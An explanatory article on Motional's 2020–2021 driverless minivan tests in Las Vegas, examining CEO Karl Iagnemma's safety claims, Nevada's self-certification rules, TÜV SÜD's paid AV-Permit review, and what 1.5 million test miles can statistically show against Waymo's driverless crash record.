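# Karl Iagnemma and Motional's first driverless tests in Las Vegas, 2020–2021

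## What did Motional do in Las Vegas, and when?

Motional, a company that develops self-driving cars, ran its first driverless tests on public roads in February 2021, using minivans in Las Vegas. Nobody sat in the driver's seat, but an employee rode in the front passenger seat and could stop the car. Karl Iagnemma, then Motional's chief executive, had announced on 17 November 2020 that Nevada had given the company permission for such tests.

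Hyundai Motor Group, the South Korean carmaker, and Aptiv, a car-technology supplier formerly called Delphi, formed Motional as a joint venture in March 2020. The company is based in Boston. Hawkins reported in *Motional is now testing fully autonomous vehicles in Las Vegas* that Aptiv held half of the venture and that Hyundai had said it would spend $1.6 billion to catch up with its rivals. Tech Brew (2026) reported that Aptiv has since cut its stake heavily and that Motional plans to open a commercial driverless service in Las Vegas by the end of 2026.

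Iagnemma led a research group on robot mobility at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and in 2013 co-founded nuTonomy, a start-up that began trial rides in robotaxis (self-driving cars that passengers hail) in Singapore in 2016. Delphi bought nuTonomy in 2017, shortly before renaming itself Aptiv, and Iagnemma went on to run the self-driving business that Aptiv later put into Motional. In Motional's *Earning our Driverless License* (2020), the signed post that announced the permission, he wrote that he had been in the industry for nearly a quarter of a century.

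### Levels, limits and seats

Engineers grade self-driving systems on a scale from SAE International, a standards body. Up to Level 2, a human is responsible for the driving. A Level 3 car may hand control back to a human when it reaches its limits. A Level 4 car needs no human fallback as long as it stays within set limits of place and conditions, and Level 5 removes the geographical limits. The industry calls a system's limits its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and times of day it is designed for.

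According to Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA)* (2021), a public description of the company's safety practices, Motional controls which fixed features the car encounters, such as tunnels, roundabouts and speed limits, by choosing the streets in its mapped routes. It cannot map rain or roadworks in advance, so it uses thresholds and operating rules to determine when conditions have passed the limit and the car must stop safely.

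In the same document, Motional divides its development into stages by who is in the car. During research and development, a trained employee behind the wheel, called a safety driver, can take over at any moment, and a colleague in the passenger seat watches the system. At the prototype stage, nobody sits behind the wheel, but a safety steward in the passenger seat has a simplified display, an emergency stop and a gentler "comfort stop". The last stage is a taxi service that needs no human to operate safely.

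The cars Motional tested in Las Vegas in February 2021 were prototypes carrying stewards who had a stop button. Several reporters called the cars Level 4 vehicles, while Motional's self-assessment uses that label for the finished taxi service. The two uses are compatible because an SAE level describes what a system is designed to do. The stewards' presence suggests that Motional was not yet relying on the design alone.

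Motional uses the term "safety operator" inconsistently, which can mislead anyone comparing its documents. In the self-assessment, it means a helper in the passenger seat, while in the February 2021 press release it means the person at the wheel.

### From the Lyft rides to the first driverless drives

Self-driving cars had been carrying paying passengers in Las Vegas since 2018, always with a safety driver behind the wheel. Aptiv opened a robotaxi service to the public that May through the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose customers could opt in, according to VentureBeat. The BMW 5 Series cars worked mainly along the resort corridor, and the safety drivers drove manually in parking lots and hotel pick-up areas. The service had given more than 100,000 rides by late 2020. The pandemic stopped it for months. It resumed in late October 2020, but apparently not for long. In the second quarter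 of 2021, Motional was again "working to safely resume passenger service", according to its *Quarterly Report for MassDOT & City of Boston* (2021).

The Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gave Motional permission for driverless testing, but accounts differ on the month. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Autonomous vehicles to be tested in Las Vegas next year*, which carried a statement from the department's director, Julie Butler, and Transport Topics' *Hyundai-Aptiv Venture Wins Driverless Test Approval in Nevada* both date the approval to October 2020. Motional's release of February 2021 and the Associated Press' *Company Testing Fully Driverless Cars On Las Vegas Streets* (2021) date it to November. October is the likelier date of the decision, since both reports that give it appeared within weeks of the event, and the public heard of it in November.

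In his post of 17 November, Iagnemma wrote that Motional would next run driverless tests on closed courses (private tracks with no public traffic) before the end of the year, and would move to public roads "in the coming months". The closed-course tests seem to have begun on time. In its report to Massachusetts for the fourth quarter of 2020, Motional expected to "increase" driverless testing on its track in 2021, which implies that it had already done some. The company also expected to drive without a driver on Nevada's public roads in the near future, but wrote that it still had a lot of track validation to do first.

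The first driverless drives on public roads followed in February 2021, after the German testing company TÜV SÜD finished an 18-month review. Motional announced them on 22 February but has not given the date of the first drive.

### The February 2021 tests

Motional used Chrysler Pacifica minivans for the driverless tests and kept them separate from its Lyft service, which used BMWs. No member of the public rode in a driverless car. Crowe (2021) reported in *Motional testing fully driverless vehicles in Las Vegas* that Nevada's permission covered the whole city, but the company drove only in residential areas and during the day. The trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International added that the cars followed defined routes in ordinary traffic. They dealt with junctions, pedestrians, cyclists and unprotected turns, in which a car must cross oncoming traffic without a green arrow.

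These conditions were easier than those the Lyft cars worked in, because a residential street in daylight has slower traffic and fewer pedestrians than the Strip on a Saturday night. It was sensible to start there, but the tests give little information about how the minivans would have performed on the routes Motional's paying passengers wanted to take.

The steward's job was to stop the car, not to steer it. For this stage Motional described a separate fallback system, with its own power supply and network, that would stop the vehicle if it detected a likely collision or a critical failure. The company also acknowledged that one person watching a car that nearly always behaves well may stop paying attention, and in its self-assessment it committed to "short trips and low overall testing volume" for that reason. The steward's instructions were still changing when the tests began. In its report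 to Massachusetts for the first quarter of 2021, Motional wrote that it was refining the rules on when and how stewards should use the emergency stop buttons, and it repeated the sentence a quarter later.

Motional (2021) said in its 22 February release that no steward had needed to stop a car so far, and a company spokesperson told Hawkins the same. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the claim, and it is hard to weigh because Motional did not disclose how far the cars had driven. The release mentions "multiple" vehicles without a number. Neither the release nor Motional's *An Extraordinarily Ordinary Moment* (2021), a company post of the same day, gives a count of driverless miles or trips, and neither do the quarterly reports to Massachusetts for the first half of 2021. The 1.5 million miles cited in both February texts are from the company's earlier driving, on which the driverless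 tests built. A record free of interventions is much weaker evidence over fifty miles than over ten thousand, and with short trips at low volume, the driverless distance may well have been small.

Some weeks earlier, Motional had given a reason for this kind of reticence in its fourth-quarter report. It wrote that data on self-driving tests were difficult to compare across states, and that a company that published its own figures unilaterally faced "competitive complications".

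### What Nevada required

Nevada passed the first American law on testing self-driving cars in 2011 and required backup drivers until 2017, according to the Associated Press (2021). The rules that applied to Motional in 2020 date from the 2017 revision. Under *Chapter 482A* of the Nevada Revised Statutes, a company had to prove it had $5 million of insurance, deposit that sum, or post a bond for it before testing on a public road. The car had to be capable of obeying the state's traffic laws.

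If no human was ready to take the controls, state law also required the car to be "fully autonomous", which the statute defines as designed for Level 4 or 5. The car had to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", meaning that if the system failed and could no longer drive, the car would bring itself to a reasonably safe state, for instance by stopping completely. A car that met these requirements could travel with no one inside, so the steward in Motional's minivans was a precaution that state law did not require.

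The applicant certified all this itself. Nevada Administrative Code's *Chapter 482A*, whose testing rules have not changed since 2018, requires a form, the manufacturer's or developer's certification that the vehicle meets the statute, a $100 fee and $12 for each set of test plates. On the form, the Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Registry Application* (2024), the company's representative initials each statement, including the one on the minimal risk condition, under penalty of perjury. The form's wording may have been different in 2020, but applicants also had to self-certify then.

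Nevada therefore did not judge the technology. Officials could check that the paperwork was complete, but the statute barred the Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles from adopting regulations that added requirements for testing. In its February 2026 presentation, *Autonomous Vehicles*, the department said that it "does not test or certify vehicles prior to testing" and that it issues no permits by level of automation. The testing rules were the same in 2020, so this description fits that year too. Butler's statement in November 2020 that the department was "excited to approve" the application could suggest a closer examination than the law provided for. Motional told Massachusetts officials that it was "updating our testing license", which is a more accurate description of the legal process.

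The state's oversight was also light once a car was on the road. A tester had ten business days to report a crash that injured someone or caused more than $750 of damage, and the department could fine the tester up to $2,500 for a violation. Local governments could not impose their own requirements, so the city of Las Vegas could not limit the tests. The department keeps testing records confidential unless the company consents to their release or a court orders it. The public therefore cannot inspect Motional's application, which might show how the company supported its certification.

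The permission still had some value, because a false certification exposed the company to penalties and the $5 million provided a source of compensation for injured people. But it is evidence that Motional declared its cars fit for driverless testing, not independent evidence that they were.

### Other companies without safety drivers

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was well ahead of Motional. It had operated driverless cars in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, for several years, and in October 2020 it opened driverless rides to all customers of its Phoenix service, Waymo One. When Iagnemma announced that Motional had permission to test, the public in Phoenix could already pay for rides in cars with an empty driver's seat.

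Driverless vehicles had carried passengers in Las Vegas before Motional's tests. The Associated Press listed a driverless shuttle that carried a dozen passengers around a short downtown loop in 2017, and driverless car rides offered by the Russian company Yandex during the Consumer Electronics Show in 2019 and 2020. Those were demonstrations tied to an event or a fixed loop, while Motional was starting tests meant to lead to a regular service.

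By November 2020, five companies (AutoX, Cruise, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox) had permission to test without safety drivers in California. Their permits restricted them to certain speeds, roads and weather. Only Nuro had begun, according to a passage from The Verge quoted that month in Lauer's *Next Time You Travel to Vegas, There Could Be Driverless Cars*. Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors, started soon afterwards in San Francisco. Its tests were the most similar to Motional's because Cruise also kept an employee in the passenger seat for emergencies. In China, Baidu began testing without safety drivers in late 2020, and AutoX, by its own account, opened driverless rides to the public in Shenzhen in January 2021.

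Motional had therefore joined a group of fewer than ten companies worldwide, though it was still at the testing stage. Under its agreement with Lyft, its driverless rides for the public were not due to begin until 2023.

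## How did Iagnemma present the milestone?

Karl Iagnemma presented driverless testing as the result of a cautious process and a step towards saving lives. He made this case most fully in a signed post that Motional published on 17 November 2020, and more briefly in a statement for the company's release of 22 February 2021. He also signed the letter that opens the self-assessment of January 2021, and he discussed the tests in interviews until early 2022. Motional's other text of 22 February, *An Extraordinarily Ordinary Moment*, has no byline, so its claims are the company's rather than his.

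In the November post, Iagnemma mostly made forecasts and described Motional's process. He predicted that driverless cars would be on the road within months and "an everyday reality" within years. He wrote that Motional had studied its cars over "many thousands of miles and scenarios". He gave no crash rate or other safety result, though he came closest when he wrote that Motional had "safely served hundreds of thousands of passengers" in Nevada.

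In the same post he put the number of rides at "well over 100,000". Both figures can be true, but only if the cars were fairly full. For example, 120,000 rides would have needed an average of about 1.7 passengers each to reach even 200,000. The cars had room for that many, since two employees sat in the front and left the back seat free, according to VentureBeat's *Hyundai-Aptiv Autonomous Driving Joint Venture rebrands as Motional* (August 2020). The passenger figure must also count people again each time they rode. Iagnemma later overlooked this when he said in a written interview with Do (2022), *Motional to begin robotaxi dispatch next year*, that Motional had introduced "hundreds of thousands of consumers to driverless technology", although those customers had ridden with a safety driver behind the wheel.

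### The word "license"

Iagnemma called his post "Earning our Driverless License". Motional certified its own cars, so Nevada held no test like the driving exam the title brings to mind.

The state's formal term is a testing certificate, which comes with special number plates. Under the Nevada Administrative Code, the certificate and plates "authorize solely the testing" of a vehicle or its driving system. To operate a car for other purposes, a company must obtain ordinary registration and file a certificate of compliance.

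Nevada had used the word before Iagnemma did. The state's first rules on self-driving cars, the Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles' *LCB File No. R084-11* (2012), provided for "licensure to test", and the department's current application form (Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles, 2024) refers to a "Nevada AV test license". In the body of the post, Iagnemma wrote more exactly that the state had granted "permission to remove the driver".

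"Earning" is the more misleading word in the title, because Nevada did not require a demonstration of driving skill. Motional exaggerated further in the summary introducing the post on its website, where it wrote that the permission allowed it "to bring robotaxis to the public in Las Vegas". The certificate covered only testing and did not authorise a regular driverless service.

### The safe route

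Iagnemma wrote that Motional was "not taking the shortest or fastest route" to driverless operation but the safe one, and that he hoped others would follow. Events support much of this claim about process. Motional had Nevada's permission by November 2020 but waited until TÜV SÜD had finished its review. No American law required such a review, as TÜV SÜD's Christian Gnandt pointed out in ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. Motional then put a steward in each car, which Nevada did not require either. The approach also matches what Iagnemma told VentureBeat in August 2020: Motional would choose new cities based on whether its system was ready and be "driven by technology, not by marketing".

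Iagnemma's comparison with other companies has less support, because he did not name any that had taken a short cut or explain what a faster route would have left out. In *Nevada gives greenlight to Motional for driverless car test in Las Vegas*, Minchin (2020) described Motional as joining Waymo and Yandex. Motional was therefore following others in removing the driver, and could claim to lead only in how it prepared.

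Other companies had little to copy when Iagnemma invited them to follow. Motional did not publish its self-assessment until January 2021, and its earlier white paper on safe design and testing, written with ten other companies, was already public. Iagnemma also credited "one of the world's most respected safety assessors" without naming it, so readers could not look it up or ask what it was examining. Motional may have withheld the name because TÜV SÜD had not finished, which would be a fair reason, but Iagnemma was still using the assessor's reputation before it had reached a conclusion. He also called the work a "close partnership", an odd description of an independent review.

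A later start can reflect either caution or a system that is not ready, and outsiders cannot easily tell which. In August 2020 Iagnemma said Motional was on track to begin driverless testing that year. The company apparently did begin on a closed course, but it did not run driverless tests on public roads until February 2021.

### Saving millions of lives

"Road accidents kill more than a million people each year," Iagnemma wrote, and he concluded that driverless vehicles "have the power to save millions of lives". Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA)* put the worldwide toll at over 1.3 million deaths a year. Preventing a tenth of those deaths would save about 130,000 lives a year, or two million in roughly 15 years, so his forecast does not depend on perfect cars.

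But a high death toll only measures how much there is to gain. To save lives on that scale, the cars must be safer than the drivers they replace, large numbers of people must use them, and they must work where the deaths occur. While most road deaths happen in low- and middle-income countries, Motional was preparing a ride-hailing service for American cities, starting with one that suited the technology. The University of Michigan's *The Allure of the Autonomous*, a 2021 profile of Iagnemma, gave dry weather, flat terrain and a lack of snow and ice as reasons for choosing Las Vegas.

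In that profile, Iagnemma went further than in his post, saying that self-driving cars could "eliminate injuries and deaths from motor vehicle accidents caused by human error". Motional (2022) was more careful in a later text on street safety, calling such cars "just one part of a much larger transportation ecosystem" that also includes streets designed for pedestrians and measures to limit speed. That claim is easier to defend, since a city can slow its traffic without waiting for robotaxis.

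### Drowsy, drunk or distracted

Iagnemma predicted that Motional's cars would "never be drowsy, drunk or distracted". This is hard to dispute, because computers do not have these failings, and it matters, because the failings kill many people. In the self-assessment, Motional cited an estimate by the US road safety regulator that human error is the critical reason for 94% of collisions, which would seem to leave a driver without human weaknesses a lot of room to do better.

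He then predicted that the cars would be "better, safer drivers than even skilled professionals", but this does not follow. A self-driving system removes some causes of crashes and can add others. In an invented example, human drivers have ten crashes over a given distance, four of them because of drink, fatigue or distraction. A self-driving car that avoids those four but handles other situations no better than people do still has six. If it also has five crashes of a new kind, for example because it misreads a police officer's hand signals, it has eleven.

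Motional's engineers were working on this problem. The self-assessment has a section on the "safety of the intended functionality", a branch of safety engineering that deals with dangers that can arise even when every sensor and computer works as designed, such as when the car meets a situation the design does not cover. In a 2021 report to Massachusetts officials, Motional listed situations its cars had met, including police officers directing traffic by hand, construction vehicles blocking the lane and rapidly worsening weather.

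The argument is also weakest when the comparison is with skilled professionals. A good taxi driver at work is usually sober, rested and attentive, so a car would have to be better at the driving itself to improve much on that driver. Motional's formal target was lower than Iagnemma's forecast. In the self-assessment, the company aimed "at a minimum" to improve on average human driving, and that average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

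Two months after the post, Iagnemma turned the forecast into a claim about the present. He wrote in his letter for the self-assessment that Motional's design and testing "ensure we're as safe as or safer than human drivers". He supported this by citing over a million miles with no at-fault incidents, a measure that excludes crashes blamed on others.

Later in the same document, the company explained that road miles alone cannot easily settle the matter, citing an estimate by the research organisation RAND that 100 cars driving day and night would take over four centuries to prove that they had fatal collisions less often than people do. Minor crashes are more frequent and so take less driving to measure, and Motional planned to use near-collisions and similar events as early indicators. But its safety drivers were supposed to take over well before any danger, so the company often could not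 observe what the car would have done on its own. It tried to find out by recreating those moments in simulation. The research plan is sensible, but Iagnemma's letter reads as if the research had already succeeded.

Iagnemma kept to the claim in public. In *Motional's driverless taxi fleet will expand worldwide after Vegas 2023 launch*, Reilly (2021) reported that he told a conference in Boston that self-driving cars are safer than human-driven ones. According to Reilly, Iagnemma also accepted that accidents were bound to happen, and that if such cars replaced every human driver, thousands of accidents would badly hurt the industry. Motional later restated the November forecast in the present tense on its home page, calling its cars "expert drivers".

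The public seems to have been harder to persuade. Motional (2021) commissioned a survey of 1,000 American consumers that September. In it, 54% said that self-driving cars would reduce the worry about drunk drivers, and 52% said the same about distracted drivers, but only 30% thought the cars would help reduce accidents and injuries. Motional concluded that the public needed more education. Many respondents may instead have accepted that a computer would never be drunk but doubted that it could drive well.

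### "Not all driverless systems are created equal"

In Motional's February release, Iagnemma credited the quality of the company's system to decades of work, a careful safety process, over a million test miles and "a rigorous external review".

The review is the best part of this argument. Passengers cannot inspect a car's software, and any company can call itself careful. An outside assessor who is free to refuse an endorsement therefore makes the company's claims more credible, especially in a state that relies on self-certification. The review would have been more convincing if Motional had named TÜV SÜD at the start. Because it did not, Motional could have kept an unfavourable result private, although people might have asked what had happened to the respected assessor mentioned in Iagnemma's post.

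However, a review of one company cannot show that its system is better than others. Motional described the endorsement as the first of its kind, so there was no other company's result to compare it with. The remaining items in Iagnemma's list are the time, effort and miles that Motional put into the system. They make it more plausible that the cars were safe, but they do not measure safety, and Waymo could have listed the same things with a longer driverless record.

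In its unsigned post of the same day, Motional repeated Iagnemma's line that not all systems are created equal and added "or as safely as ours". The addition turned a remark about differences into a claim that Motional's system was safer than its rivals'. The company gave no comparative figures to support that claim.

### Public trust and the sales pitch

Motional wrote its February texts for ride-hailing companies as well as the public. In the release, it said that driverless cars could save lives only if the public came to "trust and adopt" them, and that its safety process was meant to build consumer confidence. It also called itself the "robotaxi fleet provider of choice" for the ride-hailing industry, based on its partnerships with Lyft and Via.

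The two messages are commercially linked, because Lyft cannot sell rides in cars that its customers refuse to enter. In an early 2020 poll cited by VentureBeat, about half of the respondents said they would never get into a self-driving taxi. When Iagnemma introduced the company's name that August, he said that deciding how to travel safely "is an emotional decision" (Smart Cities Dive, 2020). In its 2021 survey report, Motional said it carried out its two-year safety evaluation partly to reassure the public.

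Motional also used its testing certificate from Nevada as a selling point. Within a month of receiving it, the company listed having "earned our driverless license" among the year's achievements in *Moving Robotaxis from Research to Road* (2020), the unsigned December post that announced a larger agreement with Lyft.

The safety claims may still be true. A company that depends on passengers' trust has a strong reason to avoid crashes, but it also has a reason to sound more certain than its evidence allows. One example is the launch date of the driverless Lyft service. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International and The Fast Mode's *Motional Tests Fully Autonomous Vehicles on Public Roads in Las Vegas* both reproduced the release's sentence about the service, beginning "In 2023". The version now on Motional's website has no date, which suggests that the company removed it later.

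Iagnemma was still promising 2023 at the Boston conference in November 2021, when the cars in the Lyft service had an employee behind the wheel. He told the audience that self-driving was "hard technology" with many difficult engineering problems. Two months later he sounded more confident. When Do asked about growing scepticism towards the industry, Iagnemma pointed to the driverless operation that Motional and others had demonstrated. "We've proven the technology is possible," he wrote, adding that the conversation now had to turn to scale. He gave much the same answer to Lee (2022), in *Motional "Ioniq 5 Robotaxi, Focusing on Cost Optimization for Global Supply"*, and said the next task was to reduce the cost of the car.

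"Possible" fairly describes what the tests had shown, though Waymo had shown it earlier and with paying passengers. It was too soon to treat the rest as a matter of cost and scale, because Motional still had to show that its cars could drive the Strip at night without help. The driverless service had still not launched in February 2026, when Iagnemma's successor wrote in *Our Journey to Commercialize Driverless Ride Hail in Las Vegas* that Motional would launch it later that year (Major, 2026).

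## What did TÜV SÜD examine, and what does the evidence show?

TÜV SÜD examined how Motional designed, tested and staffed its driverless cars, and supported testing them on certain routes with a steward on board. Its review is the best outside evidence for Motional's safety claims, but neither company appears to have published the report. Most of Motional's own figures measure how much work it did, and its accident record comes from cars with safety drivers.

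### The 18-month review

According to Motional, TÜV SÜD's experts interviewed employees, analysed test procedures and results, and checked the team's training and qualifications. They also reviewed detailed designs of the safety architecture, the arrangement of main and backup systems meant to keep a car safe when a part fails.

TÜV SÜD began the assessment in mid-2019 and probably finished it in the last weeks of 2020. Motional (2022) dates the endorsement to 2020, and Iagnemma described the assessment as unfinished on 17 November of that year. Nevada gave its permission before the assessment was finished, so it cannot have relied on the result.

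The endorsement covered driverless testing within Motional's operational design domain, with a steward in the passenger seat. TÜV SÜD's press release of 14 April 2021, *AV Permit for Motional*, describes the scope more narrowly, as "driverless test operation of a subset fleet" along defined routes. TÜV SÜD did not endorse a passenger service or cars without stewards. Motional called the endorsement "a testament to the soundness" of its technology, a broader conclusion than the scope supports.

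It is also unclear whether TÜV SÜD tested the cars itself. Its standard service includes vehicle tests and trials of the driving functions in real and simulated scenarios. Motional listed only the analysis of test processes and results, although it wrote in its unsigned post that the reviewers had access to its vehicles. Separate trials would have been a stronger check, because an assessor who works from a company's own results depends on that company to have chosen hard tests and recorded them fully.

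### How AV-Permit works

TÜV SÜD carried out the review under a commercial service called AV-Permit. Despite the name, it is not a government licence. Salzberger (2021), in *automated, connected and safely on public roads*, a set of slides for potential customers, presented the service as a way to "close the regulatory gap" for vehicles that ordinary approval rules do not fully cover. The work has four steps, which TÜV SÜD applies to three fields:

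| Step | Vehicle safety | Functional safety | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Find out which local rules apply | Work out what harm malfunctions could cause | Work out what harm attackers could cause |
| Gap analysis | Compare certificates and vehicle documents with the rules | Check whether the safety concept and design cover the hazards | Look for deviations from the security requirements |
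| Validation and testing | Vehicle approval tests | Tests of how the vehicle reacts | Security tests |
| Reporting | Final inspection and report | Safety report | Security report |

Vehicle safety covers the car as a machine, including its crash protection. Functional safety deals with malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed sensor or a software error. The customer receives a technical report on the vehicle's roadworthiness and operational safety. Salzberger described this report as a "basis for decision by official bodies", but Nevada used self-certification, so no official body there had such a decision to make.

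The risk assessment for functional safety uses hazard analysis, which Motional also described in its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment*. Engineers imagine a malfunction in a realistic bad situation and rate how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in that situation, and how easily someone could keep control. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, combines these ratings into a level from A to D, with D carrying the strictest requirements for design and testing.

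For example, suppose the power assistance for a minivan's brakes fails as the car approaches a pedestrian crossing. The harm could be fatal, and a car in a city approaches crossings all the time, so the first two ratings are high. With a driver at the wheel, the third rating may be low, since most drivers can still stop by pressing harder on the pedal, and the failure is then rated level B. If the driver's seat is empty, nobody can press the pedal, and the same failure is rated level D. A steward does not solve the problem, because the emergency stop button only commands the car to brake.

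The engineers then turn the hazard into a safety goal, for instance that no single failure may leave the car unable to brake. To meet it, they might add a second braking system with its own power supply. In the gap analysis, the assessor checks that the design includes this backup and that it shares no hidden weakness with the main brakes. During testing, engineers can disable the main system and see whether the car still stops.

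This method is better suited to failures of parts than to dangers that arise when every part works as designed, and Salzberger's framework has no separate column for those dangers. TÜV SÜD's description of AV-Permit includes "safety of use", which may cover them, and Motional ran its own hazard analysis for them. But in early 2021 the industry's guidance on such dangers was not yet a full international standard and dealt mainly with driver assistance, as Motional acknowledged in its self-assessment. TÜV SÜD therefore had firmer rules for judging Motional's brakes than for judging how its software interpreted traffic.

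TÜV SÜD overstated what any review can show when it wrote that the AV-Permit process "ultimately ensures that the vehicle always responds in a safe and reliable manner". Assessors can look for known hazards and check the defences against them, but they cannot establish how a car will respond to every situation on a public road.

### Was the review independent?

Motional and TÜV SÜD both called the review independent, which is fair in the sense that TÜV SÜD was a separate company with its own reputation and no duty to approve the cars.

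TÜV SÜD sells AV-Permit together with advice. Salzberger said customers receive technical consulting, including guidance on approval and on which regulations and standards matter. In the April release, Christian Gnandt, TÜV SÜD's vice president for automated driving, called AV-Permit a "service package" that gives manufacturers practical help with the "conception and design" of automated vehicles. An assessor that has helped design a system may later have to criticise its own advice. Neither company has said whether TÜV SÜD gave Motional such help, but Iagnemma described the work as a close partnership, so it is reasonable to ask.

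A defender of the review could reply that manufacturers commonly pay for assessments of their own products. European carmakers pay testing companies to examine new models, and firms pay the auditors who check their accounts. TÜV SÜD also could have lost far more business by approving an unsafe car than it stood to gain from one contract. Salzberger's slides list an annual turnover of €2.6 billion and 574,000 certificates.

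A review can have value even when the company pays for it, but Motional's still differed from an ordinary vehicle approval or audit, which follows public rules under an authority's supervision. Public standards such as ISO 26262 covered parts of the work, but none covered judging a driverless car as a whole. The self-driving company Aurora, in its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2022), quoted the US road safety regulator's view that "no single standard exists" for measuring how a company handles each element of safety design. TÜV SÜD therefore had to use a good deal of its own judgement.

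Neither company appears to have published the report, the criteria for passing or the fee. Outsiders therefore cannot assess that judgement or tell whether TÜV SÜD demanded changes, attached further conditions or accepted certain weaknesses because a steward would be in the car. Motional had good reasons to keep its designs confidential, but it could have released a summary of the findings and conditions without revealing those designs.

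The review still deserves more weight than a company's description of itself. TÜV SÜD's experts saw proprietary designs and could question the engineers who made them, which the public and Nevada's officials could not do. Their endorsement makes it more likely that Motional had dealt competently with known hazards, but it includes no estimate of how often the cars would crash.

### Was it the first of its kind?

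Motional called the endorsement "first-of-its-kind" and, in its unsigned post, described it as TÜV SÜD's "first-ever endorsement to operate with an empty driver's seat". Motional stated the claim more precisely in its 2022 release, saying it was the first self-driving vehicle company to earn such an endorsement from TÜV SÜD.

The claim may well be right in that narrow form, but TÜV SÜD had assessed driverless vehicles before. Gnandt said the Motional project drew on the approval of Germany's first driverless public bus. Salzberger's list of earlier work includes automated shuttles on a regular German bus route, test vehicles for technology companies, and Level 3 test fleets. Motional's project was new because it applied this experience to a self-driving car in ordinary American city traffic.

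The earlier projects make TÜV SÜD a more credible assessor because they gave it experience with driverless vehicles. They also make Motional's achievement look less unusual than "first-of-its-kind" suggests. Being the first company to pass an assessment is not a measure of safety, particularly when outsiders don't know how many others applied.

### Motional's own figures

In February 2021, Motional said that hundreds of employees had spent more than 100,000 hours on a two-year safety evaluation. That equals roughly 25 people working full time for two years, at about 2,000 hours a year each. These were the most prominent figures Motional gave, and they reflect a serious commitment. They don't show whether the evaluation found problems or whether Motional could fix them.

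The company also reported 1.5 million miles of earlier driving. Mileage, too, measures effort unless the company also reports what happened during the driving. For the evaluation itself, Motional wrote only that its cars had driven far enough to go around the world "multiple times". Two or three trips around the equator would be about 50,000 to 75,000 miles. Some of that testing was on public roads with a safety driver, and some was on closed courses, with and without one.

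On the closed courses, Motional used foam props to imitate pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles moving suddenly into the car's path. This is a sensible way to test emergencies too dangerous to stage with people. Motional wrote in its unsigned post that the technology "passed with flying colors", but did not say how many tests it ran, how many the cars failed at first or what counted as a pass. In the self-assessment, the company conceded that props may move more predictably than real people and that a large, busy junction is hard to recreate on a track.

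The only main figure that measured an outcome was the more than 100,000 public rides with no at-fault incidents. All of those rides had a safety driver, so the record shows that a self-driving system and a trained human were safe together, but it cannot show how many crashes the human prevented.

Leaving out incidents blamed on others can also hide faults in the self-driving system. Suppose a self-driving car brakes hard for a plastic bag and the car behind runs into it. The police may blame the second driver, but a better self-driving system would not have braked. Motional did not publish a count of all crashes or say who decided which were its fault.

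Motional's January 2021 self-assessment explains its safety work in more detail. Matt Wood, the company's head of safety, called it "a glimpse into the inner workings of our safety approach" (AutoVision News, *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment*).

Before removing the safety driver, Motional planned to test the fallback system in "shadow mode", in which the main system drove the car and the fallback system only recorded when it would have braked. Engineers could then check whether it would have braked for obstacles that weren't there or failed to brake for real ones. This is a good way to test an emergency system on real streets without exposing anyone to its mistakes.

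But Motional did not publish the number of errors it found or a numerical threshold for removing the safety driver. It wrote that the industry and society were still debating how rare unknown dangers must be before a car is safe enough. That was accurate, but Motional must have answered the question in some way before it sent out the minivans, and it did not disclose its answer.

### What 1.5 million miles can prove

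Motional's 1.5 million miles were far too few to show that its cars were less deadly than human drivers, even if no one died during them.

If deaths occur at random at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. After *n* miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/*n*, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no deaths would have been below 5%.

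For 1.5 million miles, the bound is 3 divided by 1,500,000, or one death per 500,000 miles. In the unit that road safety officials use, that is 200 deaths per 100 million miles. The record could rule out rates above that level but not below it.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, estimated a national rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for the first half of 2026, with 16,750 deaths, in *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. The rate for all of 2025 was 1.10, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). Motional's miles would therefore have been compatible with a death rate almost 200 times the current national average. Average human drivers would also have had a better than 98% chance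 of covering the same distance without a death.

A company would need about 290 million miles without a death to bring the upper bound down to 1.02. No self-driving company had anything close to that in February 2021, so it would be unfair to blame Motional for lacking such proof.

The same rule applies to the driverless tests. If the minivans had covered a hypothetical 1,000 miles without a steward stopping them, we could only rule out a rate higher than about one stop every 330 miles.

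### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo now has the kind of evidence that Motional lacked. It reported about 271 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. It found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

Waymo also counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It calculated that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 55 crashes. That implies about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones. For crashes in which an airbag opened, it calculated a reduction of 82%, or 357 crashes, which implies about 435 expected and 78 actual.

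The expected numbers depend on which human drivers are used for comparison. A robotaxi on city streets should not get credit for avoiding crashes on rural highways. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues matched the human figures to Waymo's vehicle types, road types and locations. Waymo employs the researchers and supplies the data, so an outside check is valuable here too.

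The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same four markets, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, TechSpot reported in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. Because results vary by city, Waymo's overall figures may not apply to Las Vegas.

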